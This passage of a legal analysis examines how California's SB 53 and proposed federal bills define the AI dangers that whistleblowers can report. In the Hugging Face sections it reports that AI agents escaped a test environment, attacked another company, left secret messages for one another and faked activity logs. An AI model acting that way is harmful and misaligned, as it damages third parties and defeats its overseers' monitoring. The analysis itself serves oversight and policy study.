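Amendments on July 8 greatly expanded the bill, requiring developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) lists these as author's amendments, so Wiener, the bill's author, formally requested them. He presented the new duties as following the Working Group's recommendations.

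The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that Wiener also rewrote the definition and changed the defined term to "catastrophic risk". A developer's activities now only had to "materially contribute" to the harm, which weakened the argument that a terrorist's choices relieved the company of responsibility. The definition also covered a developer's own "use" of a model, so a worker could report a danger from a system that the company ran internally and never released.

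In other respects, the definition became narrower. The deaths or damage had to arise from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so unrelated harms that added up to a large total did not count. For weapons, the model had to be able to give "expert-level assistance". The February draft covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, but the July text narrowed this to extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies.

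The merger also gave companies a new reason to care about the definition. Workers could report a catastrophic risk, and companies now had to assess the same risk and publish their findings. A business group that wanted less paperwork could ask for a narrower definition even if it had no objection to protecting whistleblowers. By the July 16 hearing, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The timing is only weak evidence that the merger prompted their opposition, because some of them may have missed the April deadline.

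The committee's amendments, adopted on July 17, mostly concerned companies' duties, such as independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly Appropriations Committee confirmed in August that a worker could still report activities that "pose a catastrophic risk".

### September: fewer deaths, but a narrower danger

The legislature amended the bill twice more, on September 2 and September 5. By September 2 the threshold had fallen from more than 100 deaths to more than 50, which made more dangers reportable. Most of the other changes between July and September narrowed the range of reportable dangers.

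The change to the cyberattack wording was probably the most important. The July draft covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack". The September 5 text requires the model to carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose tests show that a model can guide a moderately skilled criminal through shutting down a region's hospitals. A worker could have reported that as a cyberattack danger under the February and July drafts, and probably under SB 1047 if the model gave precise instructions. Under the September text, the criminal's involvement may put the same danger to patients outside the definition.

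The legislature also dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", leaving only a "single incident", which makes slow harms harder to fit within the definition. If criminals used a model to steal $2 billion from thousands of accounts over a year, a worker could have called that a scheme under the July version, but would struggle to call it a single incident under the September one. The legislature added exclusions for information that was publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also stopped counting a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

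Finally, the worker now had to believe that the developer's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger came from a catastrophic risk. The July text had required only the catastrophic risk. The added phrase lets a company cite the federal decisions that reject remote or speculative dangers. It may also exclude some purely financial disasters that pass the $1 billion threshold. The floor analysis of the September 2 text still describes the whistleblower clause using the old term "critical risk", so it is unclear on which of the two dates the legislature added the phrase.

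### Who asked for the September changes

The privacy committee attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns" but did not match each change to a group. Its list of changes includes the tighter definitions, the new exclusions and the removal of contractors from whistleblower protection. It does not include the lower death threshold or the phrase "specific and substantial danger", and the committee analyses do not identify who asked for either.

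In its opposition letter, the Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk "overly expansive and ambiguous" and singled out the evasion of human control as too abstract. Evasion of control stayed in the bill. Parts of the letter seem to address older drafts. For example, the Chamber objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the July text had already replaced with a count of computing operations.

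The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet went further and objected to protecting reports of danger at all. They argued that existing laws deliberately tie protection to illegal acts so that everyone knows which reports are protected, and they called "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective. Researchers do disagree about what is risky, so the objection has some force. But the danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, so the phrase can only narrow protection. Any uncertainty about its meaning mainly burdens the worker deciding whether to speak.

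The same groups argued that other laws already fill the gap, but their examples are weak. They cited California's law on unsafe working conditions, which concerns employees' safety, not the public's. They also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health, but its main whistleblower provision covers corporate fraud and securities violations.

At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, supported SB 53 and listed protection for reports of "substantial dangers to public health/safety from catastrophic risk" among its benefits. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that companies wanted less risk of bad publicity, but that point concerns the reduction in who could report, not the definition of danger.

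The final wording received little public scrutiny. The bill returned to the privacy committee on September 11 because the Assembly had "substantially amended" it on the floor, according to the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). She allowed two witnesses on each side, two minutes each. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 the next day, and PolicyRisk lists no amendments after September 5.

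SB 1047's coverage of dangers from smaller models partly survived in SB 53. The whistleblower chapter's definition of catastrophic risk, in section 1107 of the California Labor Code (2025), refers to a "foundation model" and doesn't mention computing power. The committee, by contrast, described catastrophic risk as a risk from a "frontier model", which must exceed 10^26 operations. On its face, the statutory definition still allows a covered employee of a frontier developer to report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

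## What danger can be reported under SB 53?

Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, the core of SB 53's whistleblower rules, protects covered employees (broadly, people whose jobs deal with the risk of serious AI incidents) when they report a danger, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects them when they report that the company has violated the act's transparency rules. FindLaw's copy of the section, current as of January 1, 2026, matches the wording Newsom signed.

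Under the text published by the California Legislature, a reportable danger must come from the "frontier developer's activities", be a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", and be one "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The act defines "catastrophic risk" at length.

### How the three conditions fit together

"Activities" is a broad word. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage, use and deployment of a model, so an employee could report a reckless internal test or weak security around stored model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) before the model is released. But the activities must be the employer's own, so this clause doesn't protect an engineer who reports that a rival company is about to release something dangerous.

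SB 53's phrase "specific and substantial danger" reverses the adjectives in the federal phrase "substantial and specific danger," and nothing suggests that the order matters. "Substantial" adds little because the definition of catastrophic risk already sets a minimum size, but "specific" may greatly limit what can be reported. The Federal Circuit judges specificity by how likely the harm is and how soon it could happen, so a company could concede that a catastrophe is foreseeable and still argue that it is too remote to count.

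A purely financial disaster probably doesn't count as a danger to "public health or safety", even if it costs more than $1 billion. The act's billion-dollar threshold is more useful to an employee who expects a cyberattack to destroy $2 billion of power equipment, because the resulting blackout would plainly endanger people and the employee would not have to estimate how many.

Together, the conditions can exclude both smaller dangers and unlikely ones. A defect that is almost certain to kill 40 people causes about four times as many expected deaths as one with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 (40 against 10), but it falls below the casualty threshold. The unlikely defect passes the threshold if a 1% risk is "material", but it may still be too improbable to count as specific. The clause is best suited to dangers that are both very large and fairly close.

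An employee would have good arguments against applying the strictest federal cases to SB 53. Section 5 of the act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature described whistleblower protections in its findings as a key tool for transparency. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes models that evade control, and no model had killed 50 people that way when the legislature passed the act. If a judge required a record of similar accidents, employees who reported that risk would have no protection.

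### More than 50 casualties or $1 billion

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the casualty threshold, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries would meet it. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The company's work on a model must "materially contribute" to the harm but needn't be the main cause.

The act does not define "material" or "serious injury". It defines "property" only in the chapter on companies' duties, where the term includes intangible property. A company might therefore argue that destroyed data doesn't count as property damage in the whistleblower chapter. A judge would probably reject this argument, since the legislature passed the two chapters together and gave them almost the same definition of catastrophic risk.

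*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. It calls the threshold unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's law, under which significant harm to one person can be enough. LawAI also expects the threshold to deter people from reporting, because the toll of a novel AI risk is hard to calculate in advance. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the threshold arbitrary and difficult to prove. She notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation without a monetary minimum.

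The uncertainty matters less for the largest dangers than these critics suggest. The employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, and an engineered pandemic would far exceed the threshold. The problem is worse for mid-sized dangers. An employee who finds that a model could help with a chemical attack on one building has no way to know whether the attack would kill 20 people or 200.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the act's limits to the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi argued that if too many people could claim protection, more would use it unfairly against companies, and that companies' concern for their trade secrets deserved weight. But lowering the threshold would expose few secrets to the public, because SB 53 already guards them in other ways. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press, it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests,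 and it requires the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

A better defense is that the state has few people who can assess a frontier model, and reports about ordinary defects could distract them from reports about mass casualties. But the Attorney General could also solve that problem by ranking the reports, without leaving the people who sent the less serious ones at risk of being fired.

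### Harm spread over many incidents

All the casualties or damage must arise from a "single incident". LawAI objects that a model might create a risk of hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. Suppose a model helps ten unconnected groups make chemical weapons, and each group kills 20 people. The model has contributed to 200 deaths, but no single attack passes the threshold.

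The act doesn't define "incident", and the word is fairly flexible. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. Most people would still call that one incident. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An employee could not add up the damage from these separate events to reach the threshold, but could cite them as evidence that a single, much worse event was foreseeable.

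The single-incident rule is hard to justify because it mostly excludes repeated instances of harms that the legislature chose to list, such as help with weapons. The obvious defense is that any product with hundreds of millions of users will eventually play some part in more than 50 serious injuries, as cars and ladders do. But the act already excludes most injuries of that sort by listing what the model must do for an injury to count, and giving bad medical advice, for example, isn't on the list.

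### Human-directed attacks

The incident must involve a foundation model doing at least one of the following:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
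- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The weapons item covers a terrorist who follows a model's advice, but the act has no equivalent for a hacker who uses a model as an assistant. LawAI goes further and reads the act as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, at any scale.

That reading is probably too strict. The act refers to oversight, intervention and supervision, and a person can direct an attack without providing any of these. Suppose a criminal tells a group of agents to extort money from hospitals and checks the results a week later. In between, the agents find the vulnerabilities, break in and send the demands with nobody watching. An employee who warned that a model could do this would have a reasonable claim. The claim would be much weaker if the criminal had to approve every step.

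Many real cases will fall in between. The public broadcaster KQED explained that in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had told its models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers. As agents need less supervision, more attacks will fit the definition even though its wording stays the same.

The argument for leaving out closely supervised attacks better supports limiting companies' paperwork than limiting what an employee may report. Security professionals use AI models to attack systems with permission, and many useful coding skills also help criminals. If every human-directed cyberattack counted, companies might have to treat any strong coding model as a potential catastrophic risk, because their duties rest on nearly the same definition. But the casualty and damage thresholds would still exclude ordinary hacking, and the legislature accepted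 human direction in the case of weapons.

### Public information and federal activity

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is reasonable in principle, because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. A company can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The word "form" also helps employees, because facts scattered across 50 scientific papers are not obviously similar in form to the step-by-step instructions that a model assembles from them.

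SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion changes little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

Critics object more to the exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but damaged people's health. The San Francisco Public Press reads the exclusion as leaving employees unprotected if a federal agency accidentally kills people with an out-of-control AI system. That reading may be correct when only the agency's conduct creates the danger. If the model has a defect that would also endanger other customers, the employee can report the danger the defect poses to them.

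Two facts support the exclusion. A state has little power over lawful federal operations, and federal law already gives contractors' employees some protection when they report a substantial and specific danger. But SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a defense contract might defeat a claim even when the exclusion does not.

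### Does the harm have to happen first?

According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 protects employees only when they report one of four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of the four require that someone has already been hurt or killed. If so, the act would do very little for people who want to prevent a disaster. LawAI instead reads the four incidents as part of the definition of who is covered, and says employees can report a catastrophic risk before it causes harm.

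Section 1107 lists these critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death, bodily injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

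The text of SB 53 supports LawAI's reading. Section 1107.1(a) does not mention critical safety incidents. The whistleblower chapter uses the term only to define a covered employee, who must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of" such incidents. The employee may report a danger that the company's activities "pose", including one that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Luskin seems to make the same mistake as the Public Press when she treats critical safety incidents as a standard that an employee's concern must meet.

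Senator Wiener told the Public Press that he thought the act protects reports made "before or after" harm occurs. The text clearly covers a warning before the harm. Whether it covers a report afterwards is less certain, because a danger that has passed may no longer be one that the company's activities "pose". In that case, the employee might have to show that the company had violated one of its duties.

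Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. Rosenberg is right that the employee must judge the size of the harm in advance, but overstates how certain the employee must be, since reasonable cause is enough.

The better reading leaves a different gap. A covered employee's job may include preventing a loss of control that would kill one person, because that death would make it a critical safety incident. But the danger clause protects the employee's warning only if the loss of control also threatens more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI similarly objects that SB 53 does not protect warnings about the risk of critical safety incidents as such.

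### Dangers that become violations

An employee whose warning falls outside the danger clause may still be able to report a violation. SB 53 imposes several duties on AI companies, and section 1107.1(a)(2) protects covered employees who report breaches of these duties. Other employees can report the same breaches under section 1102.5. In both cases, the employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a rule, but not a specific and substantial danger.

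| Duty | Which frontier developers | Example of a reportable violation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large (over $500 million in annual revenue) | The company skips a safeguard that its framework requires |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model | Large | The company releases a model without a summary |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large | The company withholds a summary |
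| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | The company denies that a model can help make a weapon after tests show that it can |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | All | The company conceals that it lost control of a model and someone was hurt |

The framework duty probably turns the most dangers into violations. A framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, secures unreleased weights, and manages models that circumvent oversight during internal use. An employee can then compare the company's published promises with what it does. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a model could carry out cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars, far below SB 53's threshold. If the company promised in its framework not to release such a model until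 its safeguards passed a certain test, any employee can report that the company released it before they passed.

However, this route may exist at only a few companies. As of January 26, 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

Whether a company has violated its framework can depend on the framework's wording, as public disputes over OpenAI's compliance show. In September 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An employee could check such a claim fairly easily. In February, Nolan (2026) reported an allegation that was harder to settle. A watchdog said OpenAI had broken its own framework with its GPT-5.3-Codex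 model, but OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's language was ambiguous. Companies can also loosen their frameworks, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The rule on misleading statements is also limited, because it exempts statements the company made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An employee who reports an overly optimistic safety claim should therefore have some evidence that managers knew, or ought to have known, that it was wrong.

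Protection also depends on where an employee sends a report. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, runs the channel for critical safety incident reports, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the act lets members of the public report incidents there. But section 1107.1(a) protects a report only if it goes to a federal authority, the Attorney General, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect a covered employee's warning to Cal OES about a danger that breaks no law. A report to Cal OES about a violation could still qualify under Section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency.

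### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a company can have no duty to report an event that an employee might have been free to warn about. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with the act's four types of critical safety incident. They concluded that none of the three types that require actual harm applied. The act's definition for companies' reports is slightly narrower than the one in its whistleblower chapter and doesn't count property loss from a theft of weights.

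The remaining possibility was deception, but Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to complete their task. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, but apparently not an attack on a real company, so the attack arguably fell outside the exception for evaluations. The hardest element to establish was that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, because it caused limited financial loss and no physical injury.

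The case for deception later grew stronger when the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. An official from the state's emergency office had already told an August 10 legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The office later defended the limit, saying SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

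It is still unclear whether SB 53 would have protected a covered employee who warned the Attorney General before the attack. The attack fits two items on the act's list, because the models evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision. The main difficulty is the size of the harm, since the employee would have had to argue that agents capable of breaking into Hugging Face could also have reached a hospital network or a power company, with much worse results. An employee who explained how this might happen would have had a decent chance of qualifying for protection, but probably not one who reported only that the test environment was insecure.

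The employee might also have been able to report a violation. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's specific questions about this. The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the published framework, any employee who knew about the failure could have reported it without estimating casualties.

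### Enforcement and proposed changes

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted SB 53's danger clause, and the legislature does not appear to have amended it. The state has, however, acted against OpenAI. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in late September he served a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November.

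The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. LawAI is concerned that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. If the court accepts that unsafe AI testing can be a public nuisance, the Attorney General will have a clearer way to act on a reported danger when the company has broken no AI-specific rule.

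The main proposals for change concern companies' duties. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Companies would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would give employees more violations to report without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. On September 18, Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend measures, including expanded incident reporting, by November 16 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

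Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Starting on January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish annual, anonymized information about the reports received from covered employees. This information may show whether anyone has used the danger clause. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The act does not require the department to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

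## What danger would federal bills make reportable?

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also determines how much paperwork companies must do, which gives them a reason to want it narrow. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act avoids this problem because, as Bullock and Arnold point out, the only new duty it gives companies is not to retaliate. Its sponsors could define danger broadly without creating compliance work, and they set no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

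### What a worker could report

Under the bill's text, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, a worker could report any of three things:

- a violation of any federal law, rule or regulation "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI;
- "any failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
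- an "AI security vulnerability", which is a lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means".

The bill calls the first two "AI violations", even though the second doesn't require anyone to have broken a law.

The first item covers more than laws about AI. A worker could report that a company had lied to investors about a model's abilities, or had broken export rules while selling it. Read literally, "committed during" would also cover illegally low pay for the people who label training data.

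The second item takes its key phrase from the law that protects federal employees and adds national security. It covers many dangers that SB 53 leaves out. A defect likely to kill 40 people could qualify, as could a model that helps ten groups make chemical weapons for separate attacks. A cyberattack could count even if a person directed every step. The bill has no exception for lawful federal activity, so an engineer at a defense contractor could report a dangerous military use of a model. It also refers to "any failure" without specifying whose, so a worker could arguably report another company's failure.

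Judges would probably interpret the danger phrase in line with the federal employees' cases, which offer little help to someone who warns of a remote or improbable harm. Bullock and Arnold accept that reports of highly speculative future harms will probably not qualify. The bill refers to a danger that AI "may pose", where SB 53 says "pose", and this might help a little, but the danger must still be substantial and specific.

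The security item is much easier to satisfy, because the worker doesn't have to show any danger to the public. An engineer who finds that hundreds of colleagues can copy a leading model's weights could report this access without estimating who might steal the weights or what the thief would do with them.

However, this item covers only lapses that let a *person* *acquire* the technology. A weakness that let an intruder sabotage a model without copying it would not count. The flaw that let OpenAI's model out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems probably wouldn't count either, since nobody acquired the model. An employee who warned about that flaw would have had to rely on the danger item. The technology must also match or exceed the state of the art at the time of the lapse, so a model could stop meeting the definition within a year or so while remaining just as dangerous.

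Bullock and Arnold read the security item as covering algorithmic secrets as well as weights. The text is less clear because it defines the technology as an "artificial system" that performs at a certain level. Stolen weights probably fit that description, but a stolen document that explains a training method may not.

The bill may also fail to protect workers who attach confidential evidence, because it covers only a "lawful act" of providing information. Federal trade secret law gives immunity only for reports of suspected lawbreaking, so a company could argue that an evaluator acted unlawfully by sending a regulator confidential test results about a danger that broke no law. A judge might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

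### Which AI systems count

SB 53 protects workers only at frontier developers, but the federal bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It applies to almost any business that pays workers, and it defines AI with five overlapping descriptions. One covers systems that learn from data, and another covers any "set of techniques, including machine learning" designed to approximate a cognitive task. A nurse could report a hospital's faulty triage software, and an engineer at a startup could report a small but dangerous biology model.

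The main limit is an exclusion for any "common commercial product" with AI built into it, such as word-processing or navigation software. The exclusion presumably keeps out complaints about autocorrect and bad driving directions, though most of those would fall outside the danger item anyway because they involve no substantial danger. It has more practical effect on the first item, where it keeps consumer-law violations involving a map app from falling under an AI statute.

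The bill's exclusion for common commercial products with embedded AI could also leave out serious dangers. Suppose a popular health app tells people with symptoms of a heart attack to stay at home. The company could argue that the exclusion covers the app, so a developer who reported the problem has no protection. This would be harder to argue for a general chatbot, because the AI is most of the product and isn't embedded in something else. If the company builds the same model into a word processor, a worker can reply that the danger comes from the model, not the word processor.

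Workers have another argument because the exclusion is part of the definition of "artificial system", a term that appears in four of the five descriptions of AI but not in the one about techniques. A worker could argue that the machine learning inside the health app is a set of techniques, and therefore AI, whatever product contains it. But a judge might reject this argument because it would leave the exclusion with little effect outside the security item. A better exclusion would apply only to the first item, so workers could report a substantial danger from any AI product, however common.

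### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The federal employees' law protects a report of the danger itself, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a report that somebody responded inadequately to the danger. Whether the bill would protect most safety warnings may depend on the phrase "failure to appropriately respond".

Gitau and colleagues, writing in July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They make three objections:

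- The worker would have to establish both that the danger exists and that the employer's response was inadequate, which they call a double burden.
- The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so workers and their lawyers would face years of uncertainty while courts worked out its meaning.
- An employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient", and argue that the worker had no protection.

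The first and third objections are somewhat overstated. A cosmetic response isn't appropriate. The bill also protects information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, so the worker wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. The employer would have to persuade a judge that nobody in the worker's position could reasonably have thought it was.

But the worker would still need a reasonable belief both that the danger exists and that the company's response is inadequate, and often has good evidence for only one. An evaluator may know exactly what a model can do but very little about what senior managers are doing about it. The company might be preparing a fix in secret, or doing nothing. If it tells the evaluator only that "the relevant team is aware", it is perhaps not reasonable to believe after a week that the response is inadequate, but it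 probably is once the model has been released.

The wording also fits badly with internal reports, which the bill is supposed to protect. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can help design a nerve agent and tells a manager a few hours later. The company has not yet failed to respond, because nobody there knew about the danger until the evaluator found it. On a literal reading, the company could fire the evaluator that same day for making the report. A judge would probably try to avoid this result, for instance by treating inadequate testing as an earlier failure. Still, a worker who wanted to be sure of protection would wait to report until the company had clearly mishandled the problem, and by then the model might be public.

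The wording seems deliberate, although Gitau and colleagues suggest that it may have been a benign drafting choice. The sponsors' announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025), describes the bill as protecting disclosures of "failures to respond to substantial dangers". The idea is presumably that a company does nothing wrong by discovering a dangerous capability. Careful companies look for such capabilities and may find more of them than careless ones do. If a company finds one, tells the government and keeps the model offline, an employee who complains to Congress about that capability is not obviously exposing misconduct.

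The wording could also make some cases easier to decide. Judges are used to assessing whether a company behaved reasonably, but have much less experience estimating the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. A worker who can show that managers cancelled a recommended safeguard has concrete evidence to give a court.

A third argument concerns trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. The requirement gives a company some chance to deal with a danger before confidential information is disclosed outside the company.

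These arguments do little to justify the requirement. If a company's safeguards work, the remaining danger may not be substantial, and the worker would then lose even without the requirement. Removing the requirement also wouldn't stop a worker from using evidence that a safeguard was cancelled. And the bill already protects trade secrets by allowing reports only to government bodies, members of Congress and certain people inside the company, not to competitors or the press.

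Gitau and colleagues would delete the requirement, so that the bill would protect disclosures of a substantial and specific danger arising from AI, whatever the company had done about it. This would protect some reports about dangers that a company is already handling well. That drawback seems small, since the official who receives such a report can ask the company and learn that the problem is under control.

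The deletion would also require replacing "conduct" with "information" in the bill's protection for mistaken workers. That protection covers a worker only when they report "conduct" that they reasonably believe to be an AI violation. A failure to respond is conduct, but a danger by itself arguably isn't. If Congress removed only the failure, a company could argue that a worker who was reasonably mistaken about a danger had no protection.

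### Violations of state law

The bill's first item covers only federal law, but most of the new rules for frontier developers are state laws. Gitau and colleagues give the example of a researcher who reports that an employer is violating California's safety framework requirements. The bill would not protect that as a report of a violation. They propose adding AI-related state laws, and note that the law for federal employees refers to "any law, rule, or regulation" without distinguishing federal from state law.

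The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Section 1102.5 already protects California employees who report violations of state law, and the general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois do the same for workers there. These workers would mainly lack the federal bill's remedies, such as double back pay.

The danger item would also cover some state violations. If a company skips a safeguard it promised in its SB 53 framework, that is good evidence that it failed to respond appropriately to a danger, so the disputed wording might help a worker who reports it. The wording would not help someone who reports that a company published a required summary late, because lateness alone endangers nobody.

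Gitau and colleagues also want to add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. The bill already lists "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" and doesn't say that the agency must be federal, so a worker could argue that state bodies qualify. Naming them explicitly would be safer, especially for someone deciding whether to send documents to California officials.

### The defense-bill amendment

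The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has outside support but has made little progress in Congress. In June 2025, 22 groups urged the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley. They argued that insiders' disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". A year later, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill's May 2025 referral to that committee as its latest action.

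That makes the defense authorization bill attractive, because Congress passes one almost every year. Grassley and Coons offered their protections as Senate Amendment 6115 in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to the bill and emphasize its protection for reports of substantial and specific dangers. If so, it covers danger about as broadly as the bill does and probably has the same problem with "appropriately respond". They also write that the amendment "strengthens" the approach by covering contractors as well as employees. That would improve on SB 53 but not on the original federal bill, which already covers both.

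Senators often submit hundreds of amendments to the defense bill, and the Senate considers only some of them. The Congressional Record lists several submitted in June, including two from Grassley and Senator Dick Durbin, as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate had neither adopted nor rejected them and could consider them later. As of early December, the Senate does not appear to have adopted Amendment 6115. Negotiators from the two chambers can still add its provisions to the final defense bill without a separate vote on the amendment.

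### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft would create federal safety rules for frontier developers. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

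Obernolte had introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Representative Ted Lieu only a year earlier. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the new draft incorporates whistleblower provisions and other material from several bipartisan bills. Its remedies, including reinstatement and double back pay with interest, match those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but it omits the danger item. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office describes Section 113 as protecting employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law".

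Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection a "serious defect". He argues that a federal protection covering only reports of violations adds little, because state laws, including California's, already protect those reports. The draft would not protect people who report dangers that break no law. Bullock still considers a flawed whistleblower section at least marginally better than no federal protection.

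The section might be somewhat more useful than Bullock suggests, because the draft would also create new federal rules whose violations workers could report. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, follow them and submit to audits. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for those frameworks, which no California agency can do under SB 53. A wider range of dangerous practices would then become violations.

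Under the audit rules, auditors would assess whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, but Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if it had not. The company might only have to hire an auditor and provide access to its records. In that case, an employee who reported that the safeguards were plainly inadequate might not be reporting a violation.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the draft would raise leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowing "to nationwide standards". This is wrong for danger-based disclosures, because Section 113 protects no reports of lawful dangers, while SB 53 protects some. According to Bullock, however, Trahan's office signaled that it might be willing to fix the whistleblower section and the audit rules in a later draft.

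### The FRONTIER Act

In late July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill has no whistleblower clause, and none of the nine sections described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) deals with retaliation.

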